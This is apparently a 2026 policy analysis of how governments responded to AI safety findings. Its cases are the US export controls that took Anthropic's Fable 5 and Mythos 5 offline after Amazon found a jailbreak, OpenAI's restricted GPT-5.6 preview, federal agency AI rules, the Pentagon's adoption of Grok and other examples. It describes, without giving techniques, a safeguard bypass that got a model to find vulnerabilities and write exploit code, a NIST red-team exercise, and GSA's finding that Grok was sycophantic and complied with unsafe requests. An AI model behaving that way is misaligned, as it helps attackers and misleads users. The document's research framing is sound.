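Anthropic launched two versions of its model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers meant to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 went only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic over foreign access to an earlier version of Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive it, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that one was a South Korean telecoms company officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration threatened export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when asked. The NSA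 was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

On Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon had already reported the workaround to Anthropic. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

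Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the reason only as a "national security threat". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 pm, and by about 10 pm both models were offline.

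Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the two sides were at an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How a rule about foreign nationals shut the product down

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model, but did not order the company to withdraw anything. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The requirement therefore covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

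The rule took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many customers reach its models through other software, such as coding tools and automated agents, and Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the rule could extend to such access. An American firm with one foreign contractor might have caused a violation without knowing it. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

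The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* added that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

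It is also doubtful whether using a chatbot counts as receiving an export, because the user gets an answer and never sees the model's files. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks it now. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training on large numbers of its answers. The Harvard essay disputes this argument. The export rules do not treat sharing compiled software with a foreign national as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued in June to overturn the directive.

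The choice of legal tool also affected how many people had to examine the evidence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick could therefore restrict a product with hundreds of millions of users without asking those departments whether the danger was real.

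### Which analyses reached the decision-makers

Officials could have drawn on at least four analyses.

| Analysis | Main finding | Did it reach the decision-makers? | Apparent effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card and pre-launch tests | Stronger safeguards than on any earlier model, with no general way round them | Government testers took part | None visible |
| Amazon's report | A way to make Fable identify software flaws | Yes, at least by telephone | Immediate trigger |
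| CAISI's tests | Not public | Unclear | Little, according to Transformer |
| BIS's evaluation | Risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence | Yes, according to Kessler | Stated basis, but not public |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the Amazon report. The researchers' technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

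It is unclear whether the officials who acted on this finding had read the report. Anthropic complained on the day of the ban that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It is also unclear what the other five companies told officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that they had also found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies were passing on Amazon's result, officials may have mistaken one finding for six.

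Kessler denied that a phone call led to the decision and said BIS had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. But when a committee member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

CAISI's part in the ban seems to have been small. Transformer reported that the centre appeared to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that its director, Chris Fall, had been briefed on the model's abilities. It attributed the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the President, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders. Kessler's testimony does not contradict this, because he did not claim that CAISI had found the models too dangerous to release.

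The only public account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which says that CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already held this opinion of the original safeguards on 12 June, Lutnick overrode his own department's testers or never heard from them. If it formed the opinion during the talks, its tests may have helped to end the ban. Anthropic gave no dates for the tests, and officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, so readers have only the developer's summary of a review of its own product.

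CAISI's checks may only have given officials grounds to lift a ban they already wanted to end. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The checks are more likely to have influenced the end of the ban than its beginning, but the evidence for either is weak.

Of the safety analyses, Amazon's report is the most likely to have influenced the government's decision. Without it, Lutnick would probably not have sent the letter on 12 June. But the earlier threat and the NSA's lobbying suggest that something else might soon have prompted similar controls. A flaw in Fable's safeguards also doesn't fully explain why the ban covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the model with fewer safeguards. The dispute over foreign access better explains the ban on Mythos 5, although officials may simply have wanted to cover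 both versions of the same model.

The report's influence also depended heavily on who received it. Amazon's researchers sent it to Anthropic, which judged the flaw minor and kept Fable on sale. After Jassy described the report to the Treasury Secretary, Fable was offline in little more than a day. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a ban, so Jassy is less likely to have exaggerated the danger for commercial reasons.

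### Recklessness or a minor flaw

Administration officials, most of them unnamed, accused Anthropic of recklessness. They said the company dismissed their concerns after they told it that Fable would be the first test case for the new executive order. In their view, Anthropic could have avoided export controls by fixing the flaw or pausing access. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not surpassed the level set by Mythos. That is a sensible reason to treat Fable differently, since bypassing a model's filters is more worrying when the model is more dangerous and the next attempt might get further.

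Anthropic replied that the bypass had given nobody anything new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor, relatively simple and already known. Anthropic later reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's reaction was far out of proportion to the report's findings. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask.

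The comparison is good evidence on whether this finding helped attackers. It is weaker evidence on whether a similar technique could unlock more dangerous skills, which officials had more reason to fear. On that second question, Anthropic's evidence was that government, British, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had a large financial interest in the outcome, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the comparison.

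Officials' concern about foreign military use is harder to assess, because they published no evidence for it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic already barred access from China. A worldwide licence rule would not stop an American criminal from using the bypass, so it fitted the stated fear of foreign spies better than the finding that prompted the rule.

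Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the government had approved the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had given notice several times and heard no objection, while Anthropic claims it had explicit approval. An official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had disclosed this risk at launch, and it suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

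Much of the officials' case concerns how Anthropic behaved in phone calls. One official told Fox Business that the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A developer's attitude can be relevant, since officials who cannot fix a model themselves have to judge whether the developer will. But outsiders cannot check that judgement, and other companies could not use it to determine how to keep their own models on sale.

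### What ended the controls

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic publicly credited this specific change to an outside finding, which the Belfer Center's study found to be rare.

The change may not have made anyone much safer. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic says could find the same flaws. The fix therefore took little away from attackers, unless Anthropic's comparison was wrong, in which case the original flaw was more serious than the company claimed.

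Lutnick's letters gave few technical reasons. On 26 June he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the 30 June letter cited a new BIS evaluation and Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

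Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government research. These commitments may make later launches safer, but they are irrelevant to whether Fable was too dangerous to sell in June.

Outside pressure had been growing. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that a bipartisan group of House members had asked why Commerce imposed the ban and whether other developers should expect the same. Several outlets suggested that officials worried about losing ground to foreign rivals, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* noted that this was analysis, not an official explanation.

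Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not publish the analysis. No US law requires the government to approve an AI model.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

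- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

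Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was made public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic says its own tests showed that Amazon's technique gave attackers no capability they didn't already have. If so, the technique would rate CJS-0. Officials could accept the scale and still disagree with that rating, for example by arguing that the bypass pointed to a wider weakness in the classifiers. With a shared scale, they would at least have known which claim to test.

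The moving baseline is reasonable for ranking repairs, but every time a rival releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable gets a lower severity rating, even if the total danger has risen. Anthropic's policy requires board approval for heavy reliance on marginal risk, but the scale has no equivalent requirement.

The draft also leaves the main question of June unanswered, because it sets no level on the scale at which a developer or a government should suspend a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also opened a channel through which researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praised the channel's openness but noted that it offers no payment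 and does not cover other dangers, such as biological weapons.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol was the most capable. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first released the models to a small group of partners and told officials who they were, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

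About 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name, received access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, but *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) described them as government-approved. A complaint by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports Gold's description. He said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

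OpenAI's own test results did not warrant this. The company found that Sol had not crossed the Critical threshold for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. In tests on the Chrome and Firefox code, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

OpenAI gave a safety reason for releasing the model in stages, arguing that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that Sol's abilities were a large step up. This concern may have been real, but OpenAI also complained that the government's process kept good tools from people who needed them, and said it was accepting the preview as the best route to a wider launch within weeks. OpenAI would have had less reason to object if it would have chosen the same restriction anyway.

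OpenAI's result on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, may help explain the government's request. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much text. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that any model at or above the Mythos level would have to go through the administration. Sol arguably met that description, but no official publicly cited the result, so this is only a plausible explanation.

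OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day restricted preview. GPT-5.6's match with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cannot explain why the restriction ended, because that result was the same in July as in June. OpenAI had planned to use the preview to see whether its safeguards stopped misuse without blocking legitimate work, but its June announcement did not make the wider launch depend on any particular result. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving the model.

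### A binding order and a request

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Amazon's report, and a BIS evaluation that is not public | OpenAI's tests and a private briefing, with no adverse finding cited |
| Legal force | Licence requirement with civil and criminal penalties | Request |
| Openness | Private letter that Bloomberg later published, with no specific danger described | OpenAI disclosed the request, but the government gave no detailed reasons |
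| Who decided | Lutnick, after talks among senior officials | OpenAI, with the government reportedly approving customers |
| Length of restriction | 18 days | 13 days |

Officials had somewhat better evidence in Anthropic's case, since they could at least point to a specific flaw. The process was more open in OpenAI's case, mainly because the company chose to describe it.

The difference in legal force between the two interventions is smaller than it looks. OpenAI received its request within two weeks of its closest rival losing its best product overnight. One person familiar with the Fable decision called it a "de-facto licensing regime". Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers did not follow the executive order's voluntary route. Both companies were preparing stock market listings, which would have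 given either one good reason to agree to such a request even if it thought the request unjustified.

On 3 August five Democratic senators asked six senior officials what criteria they used to impose, narrow or lift restrictions on AI models, which agencies evaluated the risk, and which made the decision. In the letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the senators accepted that officials may have been responding to real dangers. They warned that customers who cannot predict when a US model will become unavailable may switch to Chinese ones, and noted that shares in one Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after the Fable ban.

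The senators also asked what legal authority officials relied on when they informally told a developer to change a model while raising the possibility of export controls, and how they recorded this. An export-control letter has a date, a signature and a legal basis that a customer can challenge in court, as Legion LegalTech did. An informal request may leave none of these, so officials can more easily restrict a model without showing that any analysis supports the restriction.

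## How governments treat warnings about AI they use themselves

When an agency uses AI in its own work, its officials decide whether to deploy it. In the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, by contrast, officials restricted products that private companies were selling to others. US agencies also have a written rule on what they must do with a safety analysis, and auditors can read their files to check whether they followed it.

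### The rule for high-impact uses

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21. It urges agencies to adopt AI faster but requires extra care with "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, people's rights, health, safety or access to public services. OMB presumes that diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud and identifying criminal suspects are high-impact uses.

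Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, its staff must test it in a way that reflects real-world use and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system looks for gaps. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and must sign the assessment.

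An official who has signed an assessment cannot easily claim not to have received it. But M-25-21, like California's SB 53, sets no level of risk that rules out deployment, so an official can sign an alarming assessment and still deploy the system if the agency has completed the other steps. OMB also encourages agencies to choose a signing official who is accountable for what the AI is supposed to achieve. That person probably knows the work best, but also has the most reason to want the system running.

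Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, who can waive a requirement for a specific system. The officer must first assess the risks and conclude in writing that meeting the requirement would make people less safe overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency normally has to publish a summary. The officer who can waive these requirements is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

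Small, short pilots are exempt from M-25-21's risk requirements if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Intelligence agencies are also exempt, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses of AI, so the public knows least about military and intelligence systems.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met the requirements. They had to stop any use that did not meet them.

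### What agencies did about the deadline

The Biden administration had set similar requirements in March 2024. According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies received extensions of up to a year to meet them for 206 AI uses that affected rights or safety. Agencies most often asked for more time to carry out independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks or complete impact assessments.

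Federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. For 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses and classed 445 as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in service lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from a blank entry whether an agency skipped a test or ran it without reporting it.

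FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the AI risk management deadline, and their responses varied widely (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, had the most to do, with 215 of the 445 high-impact uses (GovExec, 2026).

| Response | Example | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
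| Completed the records | VA filled in the compliance entries for 90 deployed uses | None visible |
| Withdrew systems | VA retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, and the Labor Department paused or ended any that fell short | Use stopped |
| Changed the label | The Energy Department decided that two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were not high-impact | None, and the requirements no longer apply |
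| Carried on with gaps | NASA had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use | None |
| Waived a requirement | The Energy Department waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos | None |
| Published no update | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation | Unknown |

The withdrawals are the best evidence that the rule changed what agencies deployed. VA's withdrawals amounted to about 4% of its deployed high-impact uses. But the inventories do not show whether an agency withdrew a system because a test went badly, because nobody had time to complete the assessment, or because few people were using it.

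Mobile Fortify, one of Homeland Security's high-impact tools, is an app that agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had not updated its inventory, so the public could not tell whether it had tested the app as required or should have switched it off.

Relabelling a use is the easiest way to avoid the requirements for high-impact AI. Brookings could match 207 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 with their 2025 entries. Agencies kept 175 of them in the high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies argued that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. They moved eight other uses into the high-impact category.

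Agencies also decided that 110 uses OMB presumes to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about a fifth of the uses that agencies either classed as high-impact or had to justify excluding. Some of these exclusions are surely correct, since a chatbot that helps laboratory staff write emails isn't used to decide anything important. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the process at all.

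The inventories also depend on agencies reporting their uses of AI. The Small Business Administration said it had no high-impact uses, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that it had not consistently disclosed its uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. GAO also identified ten privacy challenges in government use of AI and found that, as of January 2026, OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of them.

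Almost all these figures count completed steps. An auditor can check that an impact assessment exists and that the right official signed it, but cannot tell from the document alone whether the official would have refused to sign a worse one. To find out, the auditor would need the agency's original plan for the system, the reviewer's comments and any changes officials made in response.

### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

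Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, can learn more about officials' reasons by interviewing them. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, two general-purpose chatbots that let VA staff enter patients' information. Investigators found that 79 of the 135 prompts in a collection shared among staff were for clinical work. Staff most often used clinical prompts to draft notes and summarise patients' care.

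VA did not treat either chatbot as high-impact, so neither had to meet the safety requirements. It did treat Ambient AI Scribe, another tool for drafting clinical notes, as high-impact. VA leaders told investigators that the chatbots were like search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used the chatbots. The inspector general thought the comparison was flawed because chatbots synthesise information, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*.

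The investigators concluded that VA leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced their decisions about oversight. OMB's memo M-25-21 tells agencies to remove such barriers, so the leaders could believe they were following it even as they neglected the part about risk. VA's technology office had already warned in July 2023 that generative AI could seriously harm veterans' privacy and safety.

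The inspector general published a preliminary warning about patient safety in January 2026. VA then improved communication between its AI offices and its National Center for Patient Safety, and began working with the Defense Health Agency on a way for staff to report AI-related incidents. In June the head of VA's health service agreed to evaluate the chatbots as high-impact and to monitor their risks. Both tools apparently stayed in use throughout. VA also turned on web search in Copilot Chat, which may reduce errors from outdated knowledge.

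The warning led VA to improve its monitoring before it changed the rules for how doctors and nurses could use the chatbots. But even with better monitoring, VA would have trouble linking a mistake in a patient's treatment to a chatbot's error, because it cannot identify which patient records staff wrote with AI.

In April, two months before the inspector general's full report, VA told FedScoop that it complied with OMB's requirements. That may have been true for the 90 deployed uses on its high-impact list. The list did not include the two chatbots, so a compliance check based on it would have missed the problem.

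### Grok at GSA and the Pentagon

In November 2024, the NSA carried out a classified review of several AI models and found security concerns with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) attributed this to people familiar with the review, who said it had deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

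The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also rejected Grok during the Biden administration. According to The Wall Street Journal, officials there thought the model had weak safeguards and that xAI had not tried hard enough to find flaws by attacking it.

Staff at the General Services Administration (GSA) later assessed a newer version, Grok-4, and concluded that it was not safe or well aligned enough for general use across the government, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*. They found it too eager to please users and too easy to corrupt with biased data. In their view, without extra safeguards it tended to comply with unsafe requests in general, not just in unusual cases.

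The GSA team sent its report to the agency's senior officials. GSA kept Grok off its trial platform, USAi, largely because of safety concerns, although officials there were told to put xAI's logo on the site. GSA's Josh Gruenbaum said the agency had evaluated Grok and maintained its decision "to keep it on schedule", probably meaning the purchasing schedule from which agencies buy approved products. If so, GSA was willing to let other agencies buy a model that it would not offer them for a trial.

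On 12 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks and said he hoped to add it by the end of the month, according to *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy*, from the technology news site BGR. The controversy concerned Grok's creation of sexualised images of real people, including children. In February, xAI signed an agreement that let the military use Grok in classified systems, as a defence official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*.

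The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had also sent memos up the chain of command warning about Grok's safety. Johnson resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department was "excited" to work with xAI, and did not address the findings. xAI did not respond to either outlet's requests for comment.

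The Pentagon could have had good reasons to disagree with GSA. GSA was judging Grok for general federal use, and much of its concern was about versions without added safeguards, but the military could add its own. Some officials found Grok good at playing an enemy in war games, where it helps to be willing to say unpleasant things. The NSA's review was also more than a year old by the time of the agreement. These reasons support limited use with extra safeguards, but Hegseth had promised to put leading AI models on every classified and unclassified network in the department.

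It is unclear how thoroughly the Pentagon tested Grok. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for these contracts. She also pointed out that the department had recently halved its office for operational testing.

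In a letter of 15 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it normally tests what it buys, and how it had dealt with each concern raised by GSA, the NSA and Johnson's team (Warren, 2026). She also requested the xAI agreement and the agencies' messages about Grok, and set a deadline of 30 March. Those messages could show whether Hegseth knew of the findings when he approved the model, which is unclear from the press accounts.

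Grok joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About 3 million military and civilian workers can use the platform (Vincent, 2026; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*). The Pentagon had cleared Grok to handle sensitive but unclassified information. That clearance mainly concerns how securely a system stores and processes data, and does not address GSA's complaint that the model was too compliant.

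Grok arrived seven months later than Hegseth had hoped, but probably not mainly because of the warnings. Officials had promised ChatGPT for the same platform in December 2025, and it arrived on the same day as Grok. The delay more likely had a cause that affected both products, such as security approval or contract terms.

### Whether Anthropic or the Pentagon sets the limits

The Pentagon also had a more urgent reason to want Grok. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available in the Pentagon's classified systems, and the department was threatening to cut ties with the company. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the developer or the buyer decides what the military may do with a model.

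Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use any model it bought for "all lawful purposes", a condition xAI accepted. The military's use of Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, had worsened the dispute, according to The Wall Street Journal.

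The Pentagon's position has some merit because Congress and the courts can hold the department to account for how it uses its equipment, while a private company answers mainly to its owners. A commander also needs to know that a supplier will not object partway through an operation. But the developer usually knows more about how its model fails, and the law may not yet cover what new systems can do. A limit in the contract also binds the buyer, who might never read a warning in a risk report.

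Of Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, only the first is clearly a matter for safety testing. Testers can try to measure how often a model would choose the wrong target, which partly determines how far the military can trust an autonomous weapon. Whether the government should carry out mass surveillance is a question of rights, and a more reliable model would not make it less controversial.

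Around the start of March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from all national security systems. The government normally reserves this label for suppliers that an enemy could use to spy on or sabotage its systems. Anthropic sued. In late August, a federal district judge ruled that the designation and the Pentagon's related actions were "illegal and baseless", according to Vincent.

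The ruling did not immediately bring Claude back. A few days later, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, but the dispute had derailed plans to add Claude. A Pentagon official said the department would keep building systems that did not tie it to one AI supplier. A court can strike down the label without requiring the Pentagon to buy Anthropic's products or accept its terms.

The Pentagon thus adopted Grok and tried to remove Claude, which had done better in the NSA's 2024 review. Claude's advantage may have shrunk since then, but the companies' willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms probably mattered more than the test results. The "supply-chain risk" label, for which the judge found no basis, affected deployment much more than any of the reported warnings about Grok.

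### A NIST report that stayed unpublished

Agencies that buy AI can learn from tests run by other parts of the government only if they can see the results. WIRED's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes a two-day exercise that NIST helped organise in October 2024. Outside researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model, and found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data.

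The researchers also tested NIST's own guidance on generative AI risks and found some of its risk categories too loosely defined to be useful in practice. An agency relying on this guidance to test a chatbot would have benefited from knowing that.

NIST finished its report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it. Unnamed sources told WIRED that the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, officials withheld the findings before anyone ordered them to. In 2026, by contrast, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

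### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam ended its Smart Check AI project after running its own tests, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was a model that scored applications for welfare payments and flagged some for investigators to examine. The developers had tried to avoid discrimination by using only 15 characteristics of each applicant and leaving out nationality, gender and age.

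The developers' first tests nevertheless found that the model wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. They changed how they weighted cases in the training data, which greatly reduced this bias. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did not clearly outperform the city's caseworkers. Amsterdam abandoned the project that November.

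The tests led first to changes in the model and then to the end of the project. The decision to end the project is unusually good evidence that the test results influenced deployment, because the city had planned to expand the system if the pilot succeeded and stopped after it failed.

Stopping was also relatively easy because caseworkers could go on reviewing applications as before and Amsterdam had no rival that would gain from the delay. The political risk of continuing was high because the Dutch tax authority had recently caused a national scandal by wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A council representing welfare recipients had also opposed Smart Check from early on. The city might have tolerated the same test results if it had already dismissed its caseworkers or if the public had cared less about discrimination.

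## How other industries make decision-makers answer safety findings

In Amsterdam, city officials tested their welfare model and also decided what to do with it. When analysts and decision-makers work for different organisations, the law sometimes gives the analysts a formal role in the decision or requires officials to answer them. Two US agencies have worked this way long enough for researchers to count the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks outside experts to vote on some new drugs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes for other agencies and companies to make.

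### Expert votes on new drugs

A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States. Before some decisions, the FDA convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. For votes on new drugs, it checked what the FDA had done one year after the vote and by 30 November 2022.

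| Committee's vote | FDA's action after one year | FDA's action by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | Did not approve 58 of 66 (88%) | Did not approve 40 of 60 (67%) |

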